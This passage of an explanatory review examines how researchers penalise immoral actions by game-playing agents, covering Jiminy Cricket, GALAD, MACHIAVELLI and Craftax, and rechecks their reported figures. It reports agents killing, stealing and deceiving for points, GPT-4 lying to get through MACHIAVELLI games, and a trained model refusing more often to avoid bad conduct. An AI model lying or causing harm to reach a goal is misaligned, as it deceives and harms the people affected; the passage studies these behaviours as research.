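| 3 | Killing a person, torture | Getting killed | Saving a life |
| 2 | Theft, injury, killing an animal | Getting hurt | Helping someone altruistically |
| 1 | Trespassing, lying, rudeness | Gambling, intoxication | Fixing things altruistically |

A failed attempt counts one degree less than a success, but never less than 1. The labels are *pro tanto*, meaning an action is labelled bad if it is bad in some respect, even if something else might outweigh that. For example, breaking into a house is labelled bad whatever the reason.

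Two annotators labelled 42 scenarios independently. They chose the same combination of valence and target every time and the same degree 95% of the time. Crowd workers agreed with the labels much less when Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed them 210 labelled moments in 2022, each with the 15 turns before it. The workers considered 81% of the moments morally significant, but they agreed with the label's valence only 67% of the time and with the full label 24% of the time. An agent with a good score has avoided what the annotators marked, which differs somewhat from what a reader would condemn.

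Hendrycks and colleagues also had experts write efficient walkthroughs for all the games. In these walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earn points are labeled immoral. One game gives points for killing a lizard in a gruesome way, and another gives none for helping an old man. An agent that learns only from points therefore learns some immoral behavior, although most points come from harmless actions.

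### Three measures

*Immorality* is the sum of the degrees of all actions in an episode that are bad for others. An agent that trespasses once and steals once scores 3. Good deeds don't reduce the total.

*Percent Completion* is the share of the remaining points that the agent earns:

P = 100 × (final score − starting score) / (maximum score − starting score)

Agents usually get stuck early, so Hendrycks and colleagues started them at five different places, from the beginning of the game to 80% of the way through the expert's walkthrough. With this change, the unshaped agent met 240% more distinct moral labels. Because starting scores differ, completion is the share of the remaining points that the agent earns. If a game has 100 points and the agent starts with 40 and ends with 43, it has completed 3/60, or 5%.

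"Completion" is a slightly inaccurate name for this measure. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) points out that Infocom often gave points for exploration, and that a player can finish *Moonmist* or *The Witness* without the maximum score.

*Relative Immorality* is Immorality divided by Percent Completion, because an agent that gets further has more chances to do harm. The ratio becomes unstable when Percent Completion is close to zero. For example, an agent that picks actions at random has lower Immorality than the trained agent, but its Relative Immorality is nearly four times as high.

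### The two rules

The underlying agent, CALM, uses a small language model to propose commands and Q-learning to choose between them. Hendrycks and colleagues added what they call an artificial conscience, an idea that researchers later tried in the MACHIAVELLI games. It is a language model, RoBERTa, fine-tuned on everyday moral judgements from the ETHICS benchmark. Policy shaping then works like this at every turn:

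1. The language model proposes a list of commands.
2. The agent estimates a Q-value for each one from the game's points.
3. The conscience reads each command as a short sentence, such as "I take lamp.", and scores how immoral it is.
4. If the score is above 0.39, the agent subtracts 10 from the command's Q-value.
5. Softmax turns the results into probabilities, and the agent samples a command.

As a formula, the fourth step is

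Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 10 × [score(a) > 0.39]

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise.

Reward shaping uses the same conscience and threshold, but it takes effect only after the agent has acted. If the command's score was above 0.39, the agent's reward for that step falls by 0.5, and Q-learning gradually adjusts its estimates to reflect the penalty.

Hendrycks and colleagues also ran both methods with an oracle that supplied the true labels in place of the conscience. Each agent trained for 15,000 steps, in episodes of up to 100 actions:

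| Agent | Immorality | Relative Immorality | Percent Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among proposed commands | 2.75 | 3.12 | 0.88 |
| Unshaped | 3.13 | 0.85 | 3.68 |
| Policy shaping, soft score | 2.42 | 0.79 | 3.08 |
| Policy shaping, utility score | 2.44 | 0.62 | 3.96 |
| Reward shaping | 2.15 | 0.58 | 3.68 |
| Policy shaping | 1.90 | 0.52 | 3.64 |
| Reward shaping, oracle | 1.26 | 0.35 | 3.64 |
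| Policy shaping, oracle | 0.13 | 0.04 | 3.52 |
| Expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 0.14 | 100 |

Policy shaping led to lower Immorality than reward shaping with either source of labels, and neither method reduced progress much. With the conscience, the difference was small but fairly consistent. Policy shaping had the lower Immorality in 18 of the 25 games with the conscience and in 24 with the oracle.

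Hendrycks and colleagues write that policy shaping reduced Immorality by 64%, but their table shows a fall from 3.13 to 1.90, which is 39%. They probably divided the difference by the new figure instead of the old one. They seem to have made the same mistake elsewhere, where they describe a fall from 0.054 to 0.040 as 34% when it is 26%. They also write that Immorality was lower in 23 games, while the table shows 22.

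About half of the total reduction in Immorality comes from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*. Without them, the reduction is 26%. In *Starcross*, Immorality fell from 10.76 to 1.47, but neither agent had a positive average score, so this game doesn't show that an agent can behave well while making progress.

### Why a threshold beat a soft score

The soft version drops the threshold and subtracts 10 times the conscience's score, which lies between 0 and 1, so a doubtful action gets a smaller penalty than a clearly bad one. The agent behaved worse and earned fewer points than it did with the threshold.

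An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose that three commands have the same Q-value:

| Command | Conscience's score | Soft penalty | Chance, soft | Chance, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take lamp | 0.05 | 0.5 | 91% | 50% |
| Open window | 0.30 | 3 | 8% | 50% |
| Steal purse | 0.50 | 5 | 1% | 0.002% |

Opening the window is harmless, but the soft penalty nearly rules it out because the conscience model is slightly less confident that it is safe. If the agent must go through the window to progress, it will seldom find the way. The soft penalty for stealing the purse is only 5, so the theft remains far more likely than it would be with the threshold. The threshold ignores small differences between scores, which are mostly noise, and applies the full penalty to every action that scores above it.

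The conscience's scores were noisy. Given one immoral and one harmless command from these games, it scored the immoral one higher 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its input was only the command, without the surrounding scene, which probably reduced its accuracy.

The threshold had an advantage over the soft score because only the threshold had been tuned to these games. Hendrycks and colleagues chose 0.39 because it wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless commands in a set they had built from the walkthroughs and the true labels. They intended the labels for evaluation only, so this choice leaked a little information from the evaluation into the method, though only through one number.

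The utility version keeps a threshold but uses a model trained to rate how pleasant a situation is. This model was worse at spotting immoral commands in general (59.4% on the same test), so the agent's Immorality was higher. But it reduced the rare actions of degree 3, such as killing, more than the ordinary conscience did. This may be because killing is very unpleasant, whereas trespassing can be enjoyable.

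### A ban against a small fine

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the penalty of 10 as large enough to effectively ban an action. They do not describe −0.5 as a ban, and it clearly isn't one. The table below gives the chance that an agent takes the harmful one of two actions. It assumes that the agent has fully learned any penalty in its reward and that the two actions lead to equally good futures:

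| Penalty | Both actions have equal value for the game | Harmful action is worth 3 more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 95% |
| 0.5 off the reward | 38% | 92% |
| 10 off the reward | 0.005% | 0.09% |
| 10 off the Q-value | 0.005% | 0.09% |

The last two rows are identical. For a single choice like this, the outcome depends on the size of the penalty, and Hendrycks and colleagues compared the second row with the fourth. Reward shaping with perfect labels still left 40% of the unshaped agent's Immorality, which is roughly what one would expect from a penalty that is usually smaller than the reward an agent gains by incurring it. The experiment shows that banning immoral actions works better than penalizing them lightly, but not that a designer should prefer shaping the policy to shaping the reward.

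Where the penalty is applied does matter in longer tasks, but each option has advantages. An agent penalized through its reward has to commit a harmful act before it can lose reward for it, and in a game that accepts free text it may have to do so in many different wordings. Policy shaping works from the first step, and the shaped agent behaved better at every stage of training, which matters if the harm done during training is real.

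Unlike policy shaping, reward shaping can teach an agent to avoid situations where every action is harmful. Suppose a room offers only harmful commands. Policy shaping has no effect there, because subtracting 10 from the value of every command leaves the differences between them unchanged. With reward shaping, an agent that has lost reward in that room will learn to value it less and may stop entering it. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the oracle agent's remaining 0.13 of Immorality to situations that the underlying agent couldn't avoid. Some of these may have been avoidable a few moves earlier.

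They also say reward shaping has a "fundamental advantage" because it can take account of consequences. You can't tell from "I push button." whether the button opens a door or floods a cellar, but the reward comes after the command has taken effect. Their own reward-shaping agent got no benefit from this, because its conscience still scored only the bare command. The oracle, meanwhile, gave policy shaping a kind of foresight, since it penalised commands for what they would do before the agent chose them. No ordinary classifier can do this, so the tenfold gap between the two oracle agents overstates what policy shaping could achieve in practice.

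The Jiminy Cricket paper suggests combining reward shaping with policy shaping. This fits Neufeld's Pac-Man results, where penalties during training worked best together with a block on forbidden moves. Jiminy Cricket reports only one strength for each method, but a fair comparison would run each at several strengths and plot harm against progress. A reward penalty of 10 might have closed the gap between the two methods, or it might have produced agents that type "wait" a hundred times, as the heavy penalties in NormGym seem to have done.

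### Harm without a motive

The agents earned less than 4% of the available points, so they seldom got far enough to reach points that can only be earned by causing harm. The near-constant completion in the table is therefore weak evidence that agents can behave morally without scoring lower.

The random agent's Immorality of 2.75 supports this. That agent chose among the same kind of proposed commands as the trained agent, without regard to which earned points, and did almost as much harm. Most of the trained agent's harm therefore probably came from trying things, as people do in text adventures, and had little to do with reward. A ban suits this kind of harm very well because the agent has no incentive to take the forbidden action.

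The conflict becomes serious later in a game. The expert walkthroughs take few unnecessary immoral actions, yet they average 22.76 in Immorality when they start from the beginning. The figures vary a lot between games. Averaged over the five starting points, the expert solves *Deadline* without harming anyone but has an Immorality score of 37.6 in *Zork II*. A capable agent strictly banned from immoral actions would probably get stuck in *Zork II*, while one given a modest penalty for them could incur it and carry on. Which is better depends on whether finishing the game justifies the harm, which the pro tanto labels do not settle.

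### GALAD: changing the menu

Ammanabrolu and colleagues moved the moral judgement earlier. A text adventure such as *Zork I* allows about 10¹⁴ commands at each step, so the agent depends on a language model to propose a few sensible ones. Their agent, GALAD, learns from a language model already trained to avoid proposing harmful commands.

They trained this proposer on transcripts of other text games, some played by people and some by programs that play perfectly. For every command in a transcript, a much larger model called Delphi estimated the probability that the command was bad behaviour in that scene. The training loss was then

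loss = λ × (1 − P(bad)) × (ordinary loss for predicting the command)

where λ is a constant. If Delphi gives a command a 90% chance of being bad, the proposer learns from it only a tenth as much as from a command that Delphi considers harmless. Q-learning then proceeds as usual, on game points alone. Delphi has 11 billion parameters and would be too slow to consult at every step, but the proposer has only 117 million.

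The study measured harm differently. It ignored the degree of each label, because the crowd workers had disagreed with the degrees so often, and it counted harm to the agent as well as to others. It also replaced one of the 25 games. Its figures are therefore not comparable with those of Hendrycks and colleagues, but it reran their agents:

| Agent | Harmfulness | Completion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | 2.35 | 3.48 |
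| Policy shaping | 1.48 | 3.39 |
| Policy shaping, proposer trained on both sets of transcripts | 2.16 | 3.62 |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76 |
| GALAD with policy shaping | 1.33 | 3.54 |
| GALAD with reward shaping | 1.53 | 2.45 |
| GALAD with Delphi's judgement reversed | 2.20 | 3.49 |
| GALAD with policy shaping by oracle | 0.45 | 3.52 |

Ammanabrolu and colleagues report that GALAD reduced harmful behaviour by 25% compared with policy shaping. This figure measures harm per percentage point of completion, which fell from 0.44 to 0.33. Harm unadjusted for completion fell by 15%. The policy-shaping agent in the third row is the fairer comparison, because its proposer learned from the same transcripts of perfect play as GALAD's. GALAD did 42% less harm than that agent. Adding the transcripts had made the policy-shaping agent more harmful, presumably because perfect play includes the harmful steps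 that the games reward.

GALAD learned from a far larger judge than the policy-shaping agents used, so better judgement may have contributed to the gain along with the filtering. In a reversed version, training the proposer to favour commands that Delphi rated poorly produced about as much harm as training it without Delphi.

Reward shaping again did worse than policy shaping when both used a smaller version of Delphi. However, reward shaping used a penalty proportional to Delphi's score for how unacceptable the action was, while policy shaping used much the same method as in 2021, with a fixed penalty applied only above a threshold. Proportional penalties had already done badly in 2021, so this difference could explain part of the gap. The strength of the penalty is again another possible explanation.

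Neither form of shaping improved on GALAD alone. Ammanabrolu and colleagues conclude that shaping forces an agent to balance two goals while it learns, and that teaching the agent beforehand what not to do is easier. This is plausible for needless harm. But when a puzzle can only be solved by a harmful command, a proposer that seldom suggests that command will hold the agent back much as a ban would. These agents did not get far enough to test this either.

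### The same games since 2025

*Persona Dynamics* (Lim, Lee et al., 2025) gave agents personalities by adjusting their Q-values. A classifier labels each command as showing a high, neutral or low level of a trait, and the agent raises or lowers the command's Q-value by a fixed amount accordingly. In the 15 games where agents scored regularly, agents pushed towards openness had an average score of 6.5, compared with 5.6 for agents without a personality and 4.4 for agents pushed away from openness.

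Psychopathy also raised scores slightly, from an average of 5.3 for agents with a low level to 6.0 for agents with a high level, as one might expect in games that sometimes reward harm. Curiosity made a bigger difference than psychopathy, so a moral filter that also discourages exploration could lower an agent's score by more than the prevented harm would have added.

Language models have since made the old completion figures look tiny. Phan and colleagues ran them on the 25 games with the same moral labels, for up to 500 steps. They told the models only to finish the game, and measured progress by plot milestones instead of points. In a second run, the models also had Infocom's official hint booklets:

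| Model | Progress / harm, no hints | Progress / harm, with hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% / 17.2 | 70.0% / 21.8 |
| o3 | 30.9% / 18.7 | 60.4% / 17.2 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% / 30.4 | 61.4% / 31.4 |

With hints, GPT-5 finished five of the games. Without hints, its harm works out to about 3.4 per 100 steps, close to the 3.13 per episode of the unshaped agent in 2021, although GPT-5 got much further. Progress does not seem to determine how much harm an agent does. Grok 4 did over 60% more harm than o3 for the same progress, and when o3 was given hints, it nearly doubled its progress and did slightly less harm.

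Longer runs mostly added harm. When Phan and colleagues gave GPT-5 another 300 steps without hints, its progress rose from 37.8% to 41.2% and its harm from 17.2 to 26.2. Hendrycks and colleagues had found the same pattern in their much weaker agents, which earned most of their points early in an episode and kept doing harm at a steady rate.

Researchers still use these games to test new models. *Playing With AI* (2026) evaluates six chatbot configurations on *Zork I* and measures their progress by their score out of 350. In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced a risk index that includes the *TextQuests* harm score as one of six tests. These evaluations prompt trained models instead of training agents on the games, so they can't show whether a moral penalty belongs in the reward or the policy. They do show that models can now reach the parts of the games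 where the two methods should differ most.

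## MACHIAVELLI and shaping during or after training

The Jiminy Cricket agents usually got stuck long before they reached the puzzles that reward harm. In 2023 Alexander Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a collection of choose-your-own-adventure games that mostly avoids this problem. The player picks each action from a short menu, so even a weak player keeps moving through the story. Pan and colleagues gave their agent an artificial conscience during training. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues instead trained agents for points alone and shaped their policies after training, a method they call *test-time policy shaping*.

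### Labels for half a million scenes

The benchmark has 134 games with more than 572,000 scenes, and Pan and colleagues set 30 of the games aside for testing. The labels cover three kinds of conduct:

- *Power* measures the player's physical, economic and social influence, and the player's effect on well-being.
- *Disutility* counts the scenes in which the player makes other characters worse off.
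- *Ethical violations* come in 13 kinds, such as killing, deception, stealing, spying and breaking promises.

All three scores are relative to a random player, whose average in each game counts as 100. An agent that scores 150 for killing therefore kills one and a half times as often as the random player. Points are a percentage of those available in the game.

The total for ethical violations is the number of scenes that contain one, so a lie adds as much as a murder. Jiminy Cricket did account for severity, grading harm from 1 to 3.

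Each choice leads to a fixed next scene, so *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) takes a choice's labels from that scene. The wording on the menu may therefore not indicate the label. For example, "Follow the stranger" could lead to a violent scene or a harmless one. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, tested a misconduct detector on four sets of two-option questions built from these games. In all four, the correct answer depended on annotated consequences that the detector could not see. Any classifier that reads only the scene and the menu will miss some violations.

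### A conscience with three penalties

Pan and colleagues' artificial conscience is a language model that scores each available action for immorality, disutility and power-seeking. It works much like the Q-value penalty in Jiminy Cricket, but with a separate threshold and penalty for each score:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − the sum of λᵢ over every score i that exceeds its threshold γᵢ

When Mujtaba and colleagues retrained this agent, they appear to have set the three penalties to 1, 1 and 2. If the agent picks its actions by softmax, an action that exceeds all three thresholds loses 4, which divides its odds by about 55. This discourages the action without ruling it out, whereas the penalty in Jiminy Cricket came close to a ban, although the effect of both penalties depends on the size of the game's rewards.

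*AI Deception*, a survey by Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), reports that in the original experiments, reinforcement learning agents without an artificial conscience met the most goals and behaved the worst. GPT-4 also showed a sharp trade-off between success and good conduct, and tended to lie to get through the games.

Pan and colleagues also told language models to behave well. Mujtaba and colleagues repeated this with LLaMA 2 7B, a small model from 2023. The ordinary prompt lists the game's achievements and asks for the action that will earn the most. The ethical prompt asks the model to be altruistic, follow moral rules and avoid greed. With the ethical prompt, the model's total violations fell from 103.6 to 97.0, and its points from 12.8 to 12.4. A random player gets 12.0 points, so even with the ordinary prompt the model had an advantage of only 0.8 points to lose.

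The comparison also changed two things at once, because the ethical prompt asks only which action best fits the good behaviour and leaves out the achievements. It therefore tests a model told only to be good, which is easier than pursuing achievements while behaving well. Even so, the instruction "do not lie" did not reduce deception, which scored 107.4 without it and 108.0 with it.

### Averaging two sets of probabilities

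Mujtaba and colleagues start with a Q-learning agent that has trained on one game for 50,000 steps, with points as its only reward. They also train a separate classifier for each kind of conduct, 15 in all, on other games. At test time, a classifier reads the scene and gives every option on the menu a logit, which is higher if the option looks like, say, killing. To discourage killing, the method flips the sign of the logits and applies softmax. The final policy is

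π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_classifier(a)

The designer chooses α. At 0 the trained agent decides everything, and at 1 the classifier does.

Suppose a guard blocks a gate, and the player can kill him or lie to him. With invented Q-values and logits, the calculation looks like this:

| | Kill the guard | Lie to the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Trained agent's probability | 90% | 10% |
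| Killing classifier's logit | 3 | −2 |
| Logit with its sign flipped | −3 | 2 |
| Classifier's probability | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| Final probability, α = 0.2 | 72% | 28% |
| Final probability, α = 0.5 | 45% | 55% |
| Final probability, α = 0.8 | 19% | 81% |

At α = 0.5, the agent still kills the guard nearly half the time, even though the classifier is almost certain. Averaging works like tossing a coin at every step to decide whether the action comes from the trained agent or the classifier. The classifier's certainty has no effect when the action comes from the trained agent, so it can't prevent those killings.

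Mujtaba and colleagues trace their method to Griffith and colleagues, whose formula multiplies the two policies' probabilities instead of averaging them. Multiplying 90% by 0.7% for killing the guard and 10% by 99.3% for not killing him, then rescaling so the results add up to 100%, would leave a 6% chance of killing him.

The difference between averaging and multiplying matters even more in scenes where nobody can get killed. Suppose the agent must choose between two roads that are ethically equivalent, and the classifier correctly gives each 50%. If the trained agent takes the left road, which leads to the treasure, 90% of the time, averaging at α = 0.5 reduces this to 70%, while multiplying would leave it at 90%. Averaging therefore lowers the agent's expected reward even in scenes with no ethical content, and most scenes have none of the kind that a given classifier detects.

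Real classifiers aren't neutral in such scenes either. The killing classifier catches 94% of the actions labeled as killing, but its reported scores imply that only about one in nine of its alarms is correct. For the unfair treatment classifier, only about one in 75 is. Mujtaba and colleagues accept many false alarms so as to miss few violations, and think the false alarms do little harm because they make the agent more cautious. But a false alarm can also steer an agent away from the harmless option that advances the story. Multiplication would make each of those mistakes more harmful, so it has a drawback too.

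### Ten games

Mujtaba and colleagues tested the method on ten of the 30 test games, chosen for their coverage of the different violations. Each agent played every game ten times. The comparison includes an oracle that picks its actions by the true labels. The last column below shows how much of the plain agent's lead over the random player each agent keeps, with the lead being 29.67 − 11.98 = 17.69 points:

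| Agent | Points | Total violations | Lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on points only | 29.67 | 162.1 | 100% |
| Conscience during training | 27.65 | 105.7 | 89% |
| Shaped afterwards, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 | 41% |
| Shaped afterwards, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 | 20% |
| Shaped afterwards, α = 0.8 | 13.0 | 96.4 | 6% |
| Shaped afterwards, α = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 | 0% |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 82.3 | 6% |
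| Random | 11.98 | 100 | – |

The rows for shaped agents and the oracle are averages over ten versions of each agent. Each version was steered away from a different violation, so none was steered away from all ten.

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method behaves better than the conscience built in during training. At α = 0.5, its total violations are 5.6 lower, but it scores 12 points less. At α = 0.2, it matches the conscience's total almost exactly and scores 8 points less. The conscience therefore offers a clearly better trade-off between points and total violations.

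One likely reason is that the shaped agent had no practice with the interference during training, so it never learned to plan around it. The same was true of Neufeld's Pac-Man when the supervisor blocked its moves only in the test.

### Compared with a random player

At α = 0.5, the shaped agent commits as many violations as a player choosing actions at random. At α = 1, it also scores no more points than that player. It is hard to call such an agent "better aligned" in any useful sense, because random choices would have produced nearly the same totals.

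This raises the suspicion that randomness caused most of the improvement. Mujtaba and colleagues also ran a version with the sign in the formula flipped back, which steers agents toward harm and so serves as a control. At α = 0.2, agents steered toward violations scored 107.8 in total and agents steered away from them scored 106.0, both far below the plain agent's 162.1. Of the 56 points by which the method appears to improve conduct at this setting, about 54 also appeared when the classifiers steered agents toward violations. At α = 0.8, the gap between the two directions was 13 points, so the classifiers did have some effect at that setting.

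A reduction that doesn't depend on the direction of steering has to come from disturbing the trained agent. A few games with many violations seem to account for much of that agent's average. Its score for killing was 162 with a standard deviation of 190 across the ten games, and at α = 0.5 the standard deviation was only 22. Mujtaba and colleagues attribute the spread to the games themselves, some of which tie points closely to unethical acts. Loops may also contribute. An agent that commits a violation each time it repeats the same few scenes would accumulate a huge total until a random move broke the loop. The researchers' software for viewing playthroughs can reveal such loops.

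Single violations are much better evidence for the method, because a random player can't explain a score well below 100:

| Violation | Points only | Conscience during training | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 162 | 102 | 101 | 50 | 30 |
| Intending harm | 172 | 114 | 75 | 47 | 29 |
| Deception | 142 | 98 | 79 | 65 | 34 |
| Stealing | 134 | 105 | 93 | 71 | 43 |
| Unfair treatment | 172 | 121 | 100 | 90 | 23 |

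Here each figure for a shaped agent comes from the version steered away from the violation being measured. With α = 1, the agent steered away from killing plays like a random player but kills half as often. The reduction is real, but matching a random player's performance is a modest goal for an agent. At α = 0.5, it kills as often as the random player. The results for deception and intending harm are more encouraging. At α = 0.5, both violations fall well below the random player's level, while the agent keeps a fifth of its lead over that player.

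The classifier for unfair treatment, which was right only 67% of the time, achieved very little. The oracle's score of 23 shows that the games had plenty of fair alternatives. Its score isn't 0 because some menus contain only violations.

There is still a decent practical case for shaping after training. Training takes several hours for each agent and game, and the conscience requires a new run whenever the designer changes a penalty, while changing α takes no time. The classifiers worked on games they had never seen, so a designer can add a norm by training one more classifier, without retraining the agents. A designer who has inherited a trained agent and worries about one fault, such as deception, might accept the lost points.

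The same designer could also multiply the policies, or subtract a penalty from the Q-value only when a classifier raises an alarm. Neither method needs retraining, and both would let the agent play normally in the remaining scenes. Mujtaba and colleagues tested neither, so their results show the drawbacks of averaging more than those of shaping an agent after training.

Adding the method to the agent that already had a conscience reduced its score for stealing from 105 to 86 at α = 0.6, but the score rose to 90 at α = 0.8. Total violations fell only from 105.7 to 99.5 at α = 0.6, while points fell from 27.65 to 14.8.

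### Less killing, more lying

Steering an agent away from one violation changes how often it commits the others. Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing, physical harm, non-physical harm, stealing and power-seeking tended to rise and fall together. Killing and physical harm did so at least partly because the annotators had to mark every killing as physical harm too. Deception and spying tended to move in the opposite direction from killing, harm and power-seeking, so an agent steered away from killing could deceive more.

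They attribute this to the menus, which often set a serious violation beside a milder one, as with the guard at the gate. Discouraging killing there pushes the agent towards lying, which most people would consider an improvement, but discouraging only deception pushes it towards killing. If the deception classifier gives lying a logit of 3 and killing a logit of −2, then at α = 0.5, steering away from deception raises the chance of killing the guard from 90% to 95%.

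Steering away from both lying and killing doesn't solve the problem, because the method averages the classifiers with equal weight. One classifier puts 99.3% on lying and the other puts 99.3% on killing, so their average is 50% for each. At α = 0.5, the final chance of killing is then 70%, compared with 45% when the designer used the killing classifier alone. Mujtaba and colleagues list equal weights as a limitation. The benchmark's total also hides the problem, since it counts one violation whether the guard is killed or lied to.

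In their own tests with two targets, agents that were steered away from both at α = 0.5 averaged 96.8 for total violations and 14.1 points, both slightly lower than with one target.

Someone therefore has to decide how many lies a life is worth, and separate classifiers don't supply the answer.

### Weights for five moral foundations

A study from TU Delft gives different kinds of wrongdoing different weights. Sagar, in *Patronus*, uses Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral intuition into five pairs of virtue and vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation. The method, MFT Patronus, runs on five of the Jiminy Cricket games and changes each Q-value like this:

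Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 10 × the sum of wᵢ × (viceᵢ − virtueᵢ)

Vice and virtue are 0 or 1 for each foundation, and the five weights add up to 1. A virtuous action gets a bonus as large as the penalty for the corresponding vice.

Sagar took three sets of weights from a survey of Americans who described themselves as liberal, moderate or conservative. The weight for care is 0.262 in the liberal profile and 0.195 in the conservative one, so harming somebody lowers an action's Q-value by 2.62 or 1.95 respectively. If two agents had the same Q-values before this penalty, the liberal one's odds of choosing the harmful action would be about half the conservative one's. Another profile weights all five foundations equally.

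A language model, Qwen3-14B, produced the labels by sorting the moral events that Hendrycks and colleagues had already marked in the games. Its labels were closely consistent across three runs but matched Sagar's judgment less well. Sagar checked 150 labels, fully accepted 71% and considered 19% entirely wrong.

The equal-weight agent completed 6.3% of the remaining points, compared with 6.6% for an agent without shaping and 5.0% for one with the 2021 conscience. It collected 0.03 vices for each percentage point of completion, while the other two collected 0.09 and 0.10. The comparison with the 2021 conscience is uneven, however, because MFT Patronus looks up labels attached to the game's events, which gives it the same foresight as the Jiminy Cricket oracle.

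The agents also seemed to become more virtuous, but Sagar traced most of this gain to one game, *Enchanter*. A player who tries to walk somewhere dangerous in that game gets a warning about quicksand and stays put. The language model labelled the warning as care, so the method counted the attempt as kind. With equal weights, each attempt gets a bonus of 2, which multiplies its odds by about 7, and it gets the bonus again on the next turn because the agent hasn't moved. Leaving the reward unchanged evidently doesn't protect an agent from a misplaced bonus. Without *Enchanter*, the gain in virtue almost disappears, while the reduction in vice remains.

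The three political profiles differed in roughly the expected way on harm, with cumulative scores of 0.79 for the liberal agent, 0.83 for the moderate and 0.88 for the conservative. For cheating, the moderate agent scored lowest, although the liberal profile punishes it most. The games offer few chances for the profiles to differ, because harm makes up 64% of all the labels, betrayal 2%, and events that honour sanctity 0.1%.

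### Rewarding good conduct outside the games

Researchers at OpenAI have since used MACHIAVELLI to test a model whose training rewarded good conduct in quite different situations. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with synthetic conversations about health, law, business and other subjects. The reward in these conversations depended on 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. A second model received the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

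The first model did better on MACHIAVELLI and on 43 of the 52 other evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The conversations were somewhat related to the benchmark, since their 12 subject areas included games and strategic interaction. But in a separate run, training on health conversations alone improved results on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran a kind of control that most of the earlier experiments lack. They trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for being helpful and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. The gain therefore came from the normative reward, not from the subject matter of the conversations.

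Unlike the agents shaped after training, this model didn't get worse at other tasks. Its scores rose from 71.5% to 76.2% on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions and from 23.4% to 30.5% on a software engineering benchmark. But MACHIAVELLI was only one of many evaluations, so the study is weak evidence about how the model would weigh points against harm in a long game.

A language model can avoid bad conduct by refusing requests, much as the random player avoids it without trying. The trained model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of the time in everyday conversations, up from 1.5%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the cases in which neither model had refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

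## Craftax and the counting of violations in each episode

Most of the results so far are averages over many episodes. An agent that commits many violations in a few episodes and none in the rest can have the same average as an agent that commits one violation in every episode. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley compared four training methods on both their averages and their worst episodes in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (August 2026). The methods offered nearly the same trade-off on average, but their worst episodes differed.

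### Three rules in a survival game

The agents played Craftax, which adds dungeons to a kind of two-dimensional Minecraft. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) describe 65 achievements worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points, each of which earns points only the first time in an episode. The player loses 0.1 of reward for each point of health lost and gains 0.1 for each point recovered. The game runs fast enough for agents to train for a billion steps in a few hours, as the agents in the 2026 study did.

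Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley added one rule at a time:

- **No Killing:** do not kill passive creatures.
- **Sustainability:** do not over-harvest resources.
- **Proportional Force:** do not strike first at a distant enemy.

A program detects violations by comparing the game before and after each step. In the tests, it counted every violation in every episode. One of the training methods ends the episode at the first violation, but the test episodes continued, so they could contain more than one.

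### A penalty, a weight and a price

The simplest method is a fixed penalty:

reward = task reward − 10 × violations

In one version a violation also ends the episode, so the agent loses all the reward it could still have earned. The second method multiplies the penalty by a weight w and trains a separate agent for each of several weights. With w = 0.1, the weighted penalty for a violation is about 1.

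The third method is a *Lagrangian constraint*, which adjusts the penalty λ during training to keep the average number of violations per episode within a limit b:

reward = task reward − λ × violations

λ ← max(0, λ + α × (average violations − b))

If b is 0.5, α is 0.1 and the agent averages two violations, λ rises by 0.15 at each update. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violations. The designer has to choose the limit b instead of guessing the penalty.

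The penalty weight λ can also overshoot. If λ rises too slowly, the agent keeps breaking the limit, and by the time it reacts, λ may be higher than necessary. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treated this as a control engineering problem. The ordinary update responds to the accumulated excess, so they added terms for the current excess and its rate of change. Oscillation was still a problem in 2026, when *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* proposed a controller that also estimates outside disturbances.

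Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics in Action*, used a Lagrangian constraint to discourage immoral actions in the Jiminy Cricket games. They started λ at 5 or 10 and found that this choice affected behaviour less than the choice between fixed penalties of 5 and 10. However, λ had a learning rate of 0.0001 over at most 15,000 steps, so an average excess of 1 over the limit would have moved it by only 1.5. The two λ values therefore probably stayed well apart during training, and the smaller difference in behaviour may have come from the underlying agent, which also differed from the one used with fixed penalties.

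More recent results are less favourable. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested agents on variations of the trolley problem in *MoralityGym*. An agent with a fixed-weight penalty got a better moral score than a Lagrangian agent in all 14 comparisons. In six of them, the Lagrangian agent scored worse than an agent trained on task reward alone, which suggests that its training went wrong. Another constrained method did much better, so the poor results were not caused by the use of constraints in itself.

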